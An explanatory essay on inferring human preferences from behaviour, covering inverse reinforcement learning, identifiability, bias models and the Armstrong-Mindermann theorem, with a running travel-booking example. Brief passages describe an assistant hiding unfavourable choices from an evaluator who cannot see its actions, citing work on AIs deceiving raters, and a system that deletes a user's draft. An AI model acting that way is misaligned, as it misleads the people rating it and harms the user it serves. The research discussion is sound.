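# Inferring human preferences when they are only partly observable

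## The problem and the terms it needs

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from evidence such as purchases, clicks, ratings, instructions and complaints. Economists do it to predict demand and judge policies. AI researchers do it because a system that acts for someone needs some account of what that person wants, and such accounts are hard to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in both fields, repeats the example that nobody has a formula for a properly cleaned table or a well-scrambled egg. The values themselves never appear in the data, so the system has to infer them from the evidence.

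Suppose an assistant books travel for a user, Ana. She types that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday, clicks on one of the flights it shows her, and after the trip writes that she never wants to fly at six in the morning again. One such product is Dots, a personal agent that OpenAI unveiled in September 2026 and that can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Ana's assistant has to use her instruction, click and correction to estimate what she wants, and the estimate has to hold up on her next trip, to another city at another price.

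Such estimates go wrong quickly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, who tells an assistant on the first day that her favourite drink is Coke. On the second day it brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. Asking Kate beforehand would have helped when the assistant had no record of her preferences. Once it has a record that is out of date, it has little reason to ask, so it has to learn of the change from her complaint afterwards.

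### What stays out of sight

The assistant cannot observe Ana's values directly. It can only estimate how many euros an hour of sleep is worth to her, or how much she minds a layover. ChatGPT now keeps a running prose profile of each user, drawn from past conversations, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for taking personal preferences into account has risen from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. Even a better profile, though, is based only on what Ana has happened to reveal.

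It can't observe her beliefs or circumstances either. She may have turned down the train because she thinks there is a strike, when the strike ended on Monday. A client may have been paying for the expensive flight. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, list beliefs, goals, interpretations and moods among the things that shape a user's text and clicks but are inaccessible to a language model. Economists have long had the same problem. If Ana takes the direct flight in March and the cheap one in April, an analyst who does not know about the client will conclude that her preferences are inconsistent. Rawat and Rust describe how whole models of choice are based on the idea that deliberate decisions look random to anyone who observes less than the person deciding.

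Ana also cannot see everything the assistant does. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after the user has closed the chat. Ana gets a confirmation email but does not learn that the assistant skipped two airlines or accepted a non-refundable fare, and she may well give the booking five stars. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when a system learns from such ratings.

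The literature uses "partial observability" for both of these last situations. In Zolnouri and Cayci's work, the machine lacks information about the person and her situation, while in Lang and colleagues' work, the person lacks information about what the machine did and what resulted. Liang and colleagues also use the phrase for the hidden preferences themselves. The assistant can address the first problem by asking Ana whether she has heard about the strike, but asking her whether it searched thoroughly does not help with the second, because she did not see the search.

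### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it with four parts. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including which seats are free, what they cost, and what the assistant has already booked. An action is anything the decision maker can do in a state, such as holding a seat, paying, or sending Ana a question. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action. For example, a held fare may lapse before anyone pays for it. The reward function gives each state or action a number, which here represents how much Ana values it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

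The same model covers quite different cases. For a chatbot, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the user's prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. An economist who watches Ana choose flights treats Ana herself as the decision maker, takes the states and actions as data, and looks for the rewards that would explain them.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. "Book the direct flight if it costs under 200 euros, otherwise ask" is part of a policy. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from beginning to end, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. For example, Ana's direct flight leaves at dawn, so that trip has rewards of -1 for the alarm clock, 0 for the flight and 3 for the free afternoon in Lisbon, which makes a return of 2. The cheap flight leaves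 later but stops in Madrid, so that trip has rewards of 0 for the morning, -2 for the layover and 3 for the afternoon, which makes a return of 1.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, the direct flight still has the higher return, 1.43 against 0.63 for the cheap trip. When gamma is below 0.5, the cheap trip has the higher return, because the unpleasant part of the direct flight comes first and that of the cheap trip comes later. Ana's choice therefore depends on her patience as well as on what she likes, and someone who sees only the choice has to separate the two.

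Regret is the amount of true value that a policy loses compared with the best available one. If the assistant always books the flight through Madrid, the regret is 1 per trip. Liang and colleagues use a simpler version that counts mistakes against an imaginary assistant that knows the user's preferences at every moment. Computing regret in either form requires the true reward function, which nobody has for a real user, so regret is used in theorems and simulations.

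In an MDP, the decision maker always knows the current state but may be unsure what an action will lead to. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision maker receives only signals of the state and has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose the assistant does not know whether Ana's employer is paying for her flight, and starts at even odds. She clicks on a business-class fare. If people do that 60 percent of the time when their employer pays and 10 percent of the time when they pay themselves, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the employer is paying from 0.5 to about 0.86. The value of an action is its average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If an expensive direct flight is worth 2 to Ana on her employer's money and -1 on her own, the expected reward of booking it is 0.5 before the click and about 1.57 after.

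Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking Ana who is paying takes up her time but also makes the belief more precise, and the best policy weighs one against the other. The history also matters, because the same click can follow a message about a client meeting or a cousin's wedding. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that a reward model that uses only the click cannot distinguish these cases. A model that uses beliefs can, though only as well as it estimates them. Errors in figures like the 60 and 10 percent above carry over into the belief and then into the estimate of what Ana values.

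### Noisy choice

Ana will not take the better flight every time. The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. For two options A and B with returns G(A) and G(B), the formula is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-beta(G(A) - G(B)))).

Beta, the inverse temperature, sets how closely the choices follow the returns. If the direct flight has a return of 2 and the other flight a return of 1, then at a beta of 1 Ana picks the direct flight with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or 0.73. That probability is 0.95 at a beta of 3 and 0.5 at a beta of 0.

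The assistant can use the formula to treat behaviour as evidence of preferences. If it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that Ana values the direct flight at 2 and the cheap one at 1, or the direct flight at 1 and the cheap one at 2, then seeing her choose the direct flight once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.73, and seeing her do so again raises it to 0.88. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even use of the off switch can be treated the same way, provided one can say which options the person was choosing among and what each would have meant for the machine's behaviour. If Ana cancels halfway through a booking, she has chosen "stop here" over "let it run", and the assistant can update on that as it would on any other comparison. The difficulty is that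 often nobody observes which options the person was choosing among. Perhaps Ana never noticed the cancel button on earlier trips, in which case she was not choosing to let those bookings run.

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. Jeon and colleagues treat beta as a measure of how rational the person is, and derive the formula by assuming someone who settles for options that are good enough. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey reach the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but that the analyst sees only some of their reasons. The two accounts can produce identical data, but they call for opposite conduct. A good assistant would steer Ana away from the 27 percent of cheap flights if they were mistakes, but should leave her alone if she had a reason for each.

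Lang and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality is "false in practice". They still use it as an optimistic assumption, because they expect real people to cause difficulties at least as bad as those that appear even under this model. That seems a fair use of it, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming that some method will recover what a person values.

### What unlimited data would settle

More data reduces the effect of noise, but some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data because the unknown quantity is not identifiable. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) roughly defines a quantity as identifiable if knowing everything that unlimited data of a given kind could reveal would be enough to determine it. If beta is known, Ana's choices between two flights identify the difference between their returns but not the level of those returns. Returns of 2 and 1 give the same choice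 probability, 0.73, as returns of 12 and 11.

Partial identification is the case in between, where even unlimited data narrow the unknown only to a set of possible values. Suppose Ana now chooses without any noise, and she always pays 40 euros to save an hour but always refuses to pay 60. An hour is then worth between 40 and 60 euros to her, and repeating those two offers a thousand times will not narrow that range.

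Whether that matters depends on the next decision. If the assistant has to decide about a surcharge of 30 euros, every value in the range gives the same answer, but at 50 euros the answer depends on the value. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general criterion that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the given application.

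Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data were generated. For example, the range of 40 to 60 euros holds only if Ana understood the offers. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who misremembers a fixed share of her good flights as bad ones. She acts exactly like a user of a worse airline who remembers her flights accurately, so an observer who sees only the bookings can never tell the two apart.

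### Choice, preference and welfare

Choice, preference and welfare are different things, though everyday speech often doesn't distinguish them. A choice is an action, such as Ana's click on the dawn flight. A preference is how she ranks the options, whether or not she ever gets to choose between them. Welfare is how well her life goes for her, which may differ from what her choices and preferences suggest. She might keep choosing dawn flights and defend the habit, yet be exhausted by June. Economists often move straight from choice to preference to welfare. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that estimated consumers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and concluded from these that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. The conclusion may be right, but it assumes that people's car purchases serve them well.

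The problem of inferring Ana's values is easiest under five assumptions. She chooses well by her own standards, apart from some harmless noise. The objective she states is the one she really has. What the system learns from many people's ratings applies to her as if all the raters were one person. What she chooses is good for her. When she acts as an evaluator, a person whose ratings train the system, she sees everything the system did. Even under these assumptions, her behaviour fits more than one reward function, a difficulty that goes back to the economics of the 1930s. AI researchers later began to drop the assumptions, roughly in the order listed: good choice from about 2015, the accuracy of the stated objective from 2016, the treatment of raters as one person in the work on comparisons that began growing quickly in 2017, the link from choice to welfare from 2021, and the evaluator's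 complete view from 2024.

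## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why many rewards fit (from 1938)

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy, since nobody could measure the satisfaction they get from it. If Ana buys the direct flight when she could also have afforded the one through Madrid, she reveals a preference for the direct flight, and she should never buy the Madrid flight when she can afford the direct one. An analyst can check this using only prices, budgets and purchases. But the check does not allow for noise, so a single switch like Ana's between March and April counts as a failure if she could afford both flights each time.

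### Shocks that only the chooser sees

Daniel McFadden's random utility models, from 1973, allow for such switches by splitting the value of each option into a part the analyst can model and a part, called the shock, that only the chooser knows. As Rawat and Rust recount, Rust extended the idea in 1987 to decisions made over time. He studied a bus company deciding when to replace its engines. The analyst knows each bus's mileage, while the manager also hears odd noises and knows which mechanics are free that week.

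Without the shocks, a manager who plans perfectly would treat two buses with the same mileage alike, because an MDP nearly always has a single best action in each state. If one bus got a new engine and the other did not, the model would give the company's records a probability of zero, whatever the reward function. The shocks allow both decisions to have been the best ones, so the records get a positive probability.

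The choice probabilities follow in a few lines, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, goes through them. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, leaving out the current shock e(a). The person takes whichever action has the highest Q(s,a) + e(a). Assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(-exp(-x)). Suppose the shock for action a is x. A rival action b loses if its own shock is below x + Q(s,a) - Q(s,b). Multiplying these chances over all the rivals and averaging over x leaves the integral of exp(-uS) over all positive u, where u stands for exp(-x) and S is the sum of exp(Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)) over all actions b. That integral is 1/S, so

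P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / (sum over b of exp(Q(s,b))).

This is the softmax rule, which is Boltzmann-rational choice with beta at 1 and any number of options. Setting beta to 1 is only a convention, because doubling every reward and halving beta would leave all the probabilities as they were. Once the shocks are centred on zero, the values solve a pair of equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[V(s')]

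V(s) = log(sum over b of exp(Q(s,b))).

V(s) is the average value of being in state s before the shocks arrive. It is higher than the best Q in that state because the person sees the shocks before choosing.

Economists use the Gumbel curve largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust point out that normally distributed shocks, which might seem more natural, give no such formula and need heavy computation. The model also assumes that each period's shocks are independent of earlier ones, which would be false if a client paid for Ana's flights all spring.

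### Picking one reward out of many

Computer scientists took up the problem more than a decade after Rust. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe every reward function for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that some of these are useless. For example, if every state and action has a reward of zero, all policies are equally good, so the observed one is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another example, in which the action the person takes in each state has any positive reward and every other action has a reward of zero. With this kind of reward function, the explanation for a driver always turning left at a certain junction would be that the driver likes turning left there.

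To choose among the many rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and that any list of features misses something the person cared about.

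In 2008 they proposed maximum entropy IRL, which they applied to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method describes each state and action by features f(s,a), such as minutes on a motorway or the number of left turns, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them with unknown weights theta. Many policies would produce the same average feature counts as the drivers. The method picks the most random of these, on the grounds that anything more orderly would assume something the data do not support. That policy turns out to be a softmax. The search for the weights goes like this:

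1. Add up the features along each observed trajectory, discounting if necessary, and average over the trajectories. These are the observed feature counts.
2. Start with any weights and work out the reward of each state and action.
3. Solve the equations for Q and V, working backwards from the end of the trip, and turn Q into choice probabilities. This is the backward pass.
4. Follow those probabilities forwards from the starting point to find how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, and add up the features. These are the predicted feature counts.
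5. Change each weight by a small multiple of its observed count minus its predicted count, and go back to step 3 with the new rewards until the two agree.

The difference in step 5 is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the procedure is also ordinary maximum likelihood. This is easiest to see when actions have deterministic outcomes. A trajectory with total features F then has probability exp(theta · F)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(theta · F) over all trajectories. The log of this probability is theta · F - log Z, and its gradient with respect to theta is F minus the feature count that the model expects.

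Suppose that on 100 trips Ana took the dawn flight, which requires an early alarm, 73 times and the flight with a layover 27 times. The model gives one weight to the alarm and one to the layover. With both weights at zero, it predicts 0.5 alarms and 0.5 layovers per trip, while the observed averages are 0.73 and 0.27. A step of size 1 moves the weights to 0.23 and -0.23, which raises the predicted share of dawn flights to 61 percent. After more steps, the weights settle near 0.5 for the alarm and -0.5 for the layover. The predictions now match Ana's choices, but the weights imply that she enjoys early alarms. Her actual rewards were -1 for the alarm and -2 for the layover, and the model fits anyway because her choices depend only on the difference between the two, which is 1 in both cases. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025)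 gives a simpler example of the same ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

In settings where chance matters, the 2008 version biased the policy towards risk because it measured randomness over whole trajectories, including randomness that came from the world rather than the person. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the person's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the corrected version the most popular formulation of IRL.

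### One formula with two meanings

The economists and the computer scientists had arrived at the same model. The machine-learning version replaces the hidden shocks with a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of the person's choice probabilities (the average of -log P). Suppose she picks probabilities q(a) to maximise the sum of q(a)Q(s,a) plus this bonus. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s,a) - log q(a) = constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), which is softmax again. The maximum is log(sum over b of exp(Q(s,b))), which is V(s) again. Kang proves that with centred shocks of unit spread and an entropy weight of 1, the two versions have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no one could tell them apart from a record of states and actions.

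The entropy bonus equals the average shock of the option the person chooses. An unlikely option is chosen only when its shock is large, and when an option with probability P is chosen, its shock averages -log P. On the 27 percent of trips when Ana flies through Madrid, her hidden reasons for doing so are worth 1.31 to her on average.

In this model, whether an assistant should overrule Ana depends on where the noise comes from. With returns of 2 and 1, V is 2.31. If the noise comes from private reasons, an assistant that always books the direct flight cuts her average from 2.31 per trip to 2. If the noise is error, the same assistant raises it from 1.73 to 2. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, rightly warns that "formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence".

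Rawat and Rust reasonably doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They mention a more plausible reading, from Matejka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. Ana might take the worse flight because comparing the flights properly was not worth the effort, which would be neither a private reason nor quite a mistake.

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

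Ana's imaginary fondness for alarm clocks is a small case of a general result. Let Phi be any function that gives a number to each state, and use it to build a new reward from r:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[Phi(s')] - Phi(s).

The change subtracts Phi(s) from the person's reward when she leaves each state and adds gamma Phi(s') when she reaches the next. Along any trajectory these amounts cancel, because whatever is added on arrival is subtracted one step later. Only the first subtraction remains, and it is the same whatever she does.

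The proof for noisy choice is just as short. Guess that the new values are Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Phi(s). Subtracting the same number from every Q in a state subtracts it from V as well, so V'(s) = V(s) - Phi(s). Then

r'(s,a) + gamma E[V'(s')] = r(s,a) + gamma E[V(s')] - Phi(s) = Q'(s,a).

The guess therefore satisfies the equations, and it is the only solution when gamma is below 1. In the softmax rule, the factor exp(-Phi(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so r and r' produce the same choice probabilities in every state.

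No other rewards do this. The logarithm of a choice probability is Q(s,a) - V(s), so if two rewards give the same probabilities, Q'(s,a) - Q(s,a) must equal V'(s) - V(s), which does not depend on the action. Writing this difference as -Phi(s) and substituting it into r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma E[V(s')] gives the formula for r'. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the result for the economists' model, and Cao and colleagues with stating it for entropy-regularised MDPs. Cao and colleagues also explain it by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they give only n(k - 1) independent constraints and leave one number per state undetermined, however much behaviour is observed.

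A small example shows when this is a problem. Ana takes each trip with either a big airline or a budget one. Flying with the big airline gives her gold status on her next trip, and flying with the budget airline returns her to standard status. Gold status lets her use the airport lounge whichever airline she is flying with. Gamma is 0.9. One possibility is that Ana finds the big airline more comfortable, which is worth 1 to her, and never visits the lounge. Setting Phi to 0 for standard status and -2 for gold in the formula gives a second possibility, in which she loves the lounge.

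| Status now | Airline | Next status | Comfort reward | Lounge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Big | Gold | 1 | -0.8 |
| Standard | Budget | Standard | 0 | 0 |
| Gold | Big | Gold | 1 | 1.2 |
| Gold | Budget | Standard | 0 | 2 |

Under the lounge reward, Ana dislikes flying with the big airline, which lowers her reward by 0.8, but gold status is worth 2 to her. She puts up with the flight to get the lounge on her next trip, which is worth 1.8 after discounting. The big airline's net advantage is 1 under either reward, so she chooses it 73 percent of the time, whatever her current status.

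Then the airline ends the scheme, and everyone has standard status from the next trip on. Under the comfort reward, the big airline is still better by 1, and Ana should still take it. Under the lounge reward, the big airline now offers only an unpleasant flight, so the budget airline is better by 0.8, and Ana would choose the big one only 31 percent of the time. An assistant with a perfect record of her past bookings has no basis for choosing between these two predictions.

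This is compatible with an older theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who showed that adding gamma Phi(s') - Phi(s) to a reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Engineers use this method, called potential-based shaping, to give a learning system hints without changing its task. The added bonus depends on the state that actually comes next, so if the airline ended the scheme, the bonus for flying with it would change too. A reward estimated from behaviour, by contrast, is a table of numbers for states and actions that already includes the old scheme's consequences.

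The ambiguity does little harm, though, as long as the world stays the same. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that behaviour identifies the difference in value between any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Under both of Ana's possible rewards, always flying with the big airline beats always flying budget by 10 in the long run. An analyst can use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward and get 10 again. All of these rewards also give the same prediction of what people will do when a platform removes one of their options. But after the scheme ends, the big airline is still ahead by 10 under the comfort reward, while under the lounge reward it is behind by 8.

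### Ways to pin the reward down

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor. Suppose the analyst sets the budget flight to zero in both states. The equations for that action then involve only V and the observed probabilities:

V(s) = gamma E[V(s')] - log P(budget in s).

Here V is 13.13 for both states, and the reward for the big airline, log P + V - gamma E[V(s')], is 1, so the analyst has recovered the comfort reward. But if Ana actually loves the lounge, a budget flight with gold status is worth 2, not 0. The analyst would still recover the comfort reward, fit her bookings perfectly, and predict that she will stay with the big airline after the scheme ends.

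Kang says that the anchor is "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the environment where the data come from, since an anchored reward can reproduce any choice probabilities there. The example above supports Rawat and Rust on predictions about a changed environment, which depend on whether the anchor is true. Rawat and Rust describe a case where the anchor is believable, a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serial fiction. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so the reward for stopping is plausibly zero. Van der Laan and colleagues loosen the requirement. Their analyst needs to know only the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and could take it from other data that include rewards.

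Another way is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Ana's bookings before and after the end of the scheme would be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition for sufficient difference, which is that no non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, lead to the same shaped reward. Suppose the analyst had watched Ana first in a year when all customers had standard status and then in a year when they all had gold. These environments differ a great deal, but her choice of airline could not affect her status in either, so her bookings would never show what the lounge is worth to her.

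This approach requires someone to change the person's environment while her tastes stay the same. Varying the discount factor is even harder, because nobody can set how patient Ana is. One could compare her with a more patient traveller, but only by assuming that the two want the same things. Environments that differ only slightly help less in practice than in the theorem, because with limited data, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that bounds the error by how much the environments' dynamics differ.

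The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, trains a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and tries to split what it learns into a reward and a potential. In one experiment, its designers trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. Using the learned reward, the robot developed a new way of crawling, while a rival method that had absorbed the old dynamics failed completely. But Kang shows that the split is guaranteed only if the reward depends only on the state, each action's outcome is certain, the states are well connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

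Ana's bookings show how much the choice of restriction matters. If her reward can depend only on her status, exactly one reward fits, apart from an added constant: gold is worth 1.11 and she does not care which airline she flies with. This reward reproduces her 73 percent exactly, and it predicts that the figure will be 50 percent once the scheme ends, because she will be indifferent. The anchor predicts 73 percent, and if she is the lounge lover, the true figure is 31 percent. Shehab and colleagues use milder restrictions. They look for the reward that changes least often over time, which they can find exactly with an efficient algorithm, or the one that needs the fewest features. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose among rewards that fit equally well, but people's tastes may not be simple.

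Past behaviour cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so the best check is whether the model predicts behaviour after a change that was not in its data. Rawat and Rust mention work by Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. That is good evidence for the assumptions in that setting, but not for an assistant with different users and different assumptions.

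### Routes on Google Maps

The largest published application is a study of route choice by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, one for each stretch of road, and described the roads by features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Rawat and Rust report that the fitted model had 360 million parameters and that the data covered 110 million trips.

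Step 3 of the maximum entropy algorithm, the backward pass, takes a lot of computation on a map of this size. The researchers therefore divided the world into regions. Within each region, they allowed for noisy choice only over the first stretch of a route and used a fast search to find the single best path for the rest. Learning rewards rather than policies was also practical, because one reward function works for every destination, while a policy needs separate instructions for each.

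They report that recommended routes exactly matched drivers' routes 16 percent more often than before for cars and 24 percent more often for two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 percent, for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties, to 49.6 percent. The overlap between recommended and actual routes rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72. Most of the improvement seems to have come from richer descriptions of what drivers want rather than better inference. In a smaller test on selected cities, replacing a simple linear reward with the richest one raised exact matches from 45.5 to 50.3 percent, while three algorithms using the richest reward all scored between 49.9 and 50.3 percent. The trips came from people who were navigating with the app, so some of the routes must have been the app's own suggestions.

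With this many trips, sampling error is a minor worry, and recent theory suggests it is smaller still. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards linear in their features, the gap between the expert's behaviour and the imitation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times more data now cuts the bound a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The squared error in the reward weights falls at the same rate, but this error is measured in a way that ignores changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour. More data therefore brings the analyst closer to the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, but does not narrow that set.

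The set is small enough for Google's purpose. The model attaches a reward to each move from one stretch of road to the next, the outcome of every move is certain, and there is no discounting. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every route between a given start and destination, so it cannot change which route is best, even if a road closes. Shaping could matter if a city used the same rewards to forecast traffic on a road not yet built, because the city would have to estimate the new road's reward from others that may all be shifted. And if drivers avoid the ring road because they wrongly expect a jam there, their mistake will appear in the model as a dislike of the ring road.

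## People who plan badly or hold false beliefs (from 2015)

Drivers who avoid the ring road because they wrongly expect a jam make the same mistake every morning, so recording more of their trips does not average it out. A model that explains behavior using only a reward and random noise cannot represent this mistake. It attributes any behavior too regular to be noise to the reward.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model in which people can hold false beliefs and abandon their own plans. They explain abandoned plans by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and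 the $110 due the next day is worth 55, so the person takes the $100 instead. Discounting by a constant factor gamma per step never produces this reversal.

In their main example, Alice wants lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which leads past a donut shop, and stops there for a donut, although another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. No fixed ranking of donuts and vegetables explains her choice, but discounting rewards that are further away can. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and the cafe 14, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. The near branch is three steps from her starting point, the far branch four and the cafe six. At the start, the cafe is worth 14/7, or 2, and the nearest donut 1.5, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the far branch, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth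 4.67, so she buys the donut. Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers then gave the model three lunches, two that ended in donuts and one in which the person took Beth's detour to the cafe. The model inferred a 0.59 probability that she prefers the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that she prefers donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 54 percent thought that she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the model, since an evenly split population could easily produce the same result. Better support comes from other participants, who explained Alice's and Beth's walks in their own words. Few of them gave a reason that the model could not represent. The participants mentioned temptation, a liking for one branch, not knowing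 about the nearer branch, and a noodle shop that the walker wrongly thought was open.

More data would make the noise model worse. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, one in which she prefers donuts and chooses them two times in three, and one in which she prefers the alternative and chooses donuts one time in three. If she chooses donuts at two of three lunches, the odds favour the first hypothesis by 2 to 1. If she chooses them at twenty of thirty, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1.

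Checking the model's predictions may not expose the error either. If Ana spends 99 evenings on Portuguese vocabulary to pass an exam on the hundredth, a model in which she loves vocabulary drills is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that has her goal right but misjudges which evenings she takes off could easily score lower. But the first model could wrongly predict that she would turn down a course that would get her through the exam in ten evenings.

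Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that explains the student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. The paper cites Steinhardt and Evans's warning that a wrong model of bias can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

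Even unlimited data and computing power might not be enough to solve this. In what Paul Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem", a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers that problem wide open. A perfect model of the person lets the system imitate them, but to do better than they do, it must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

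### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between -1 and 1, and p is a planner that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy pi if p(R) = pi. The observer knows pi completely, as in Christiano's problem, and has to find the right pair.

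The theorem is that for every policy pi and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = pi. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces pi whatever reward function it receives. So if Ana always takes the dawn flight, her behaviour is compatible with loving sleep, hating sleep, or having any other preference.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple, and the researchers call them degenerate. They appear below, after the kind of account a friend of Ana's might give.

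| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the dawn flights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but forgets how tired she will be | Values sleep and free afternoons | Some of them are mistakes |
| Indifferent: produces her policy from any reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every one is perfect |
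| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every one is the worst she could do |

An assistant that believed the greedy account would copy Ana exactly, and one that believed the anti-greedy account would do anything else. Further observation can't help, because the policy already covers every situation she might face and all four pairs predict the same actions in each. Potential shaping also leaves the reward ambiguous, but watching her before and after the airline changed its loyalty scheme could reduce that ambiguity. Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit all the data so far, but they can usually look for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. No experiment that records only behaviour can distinguish between these pairs.

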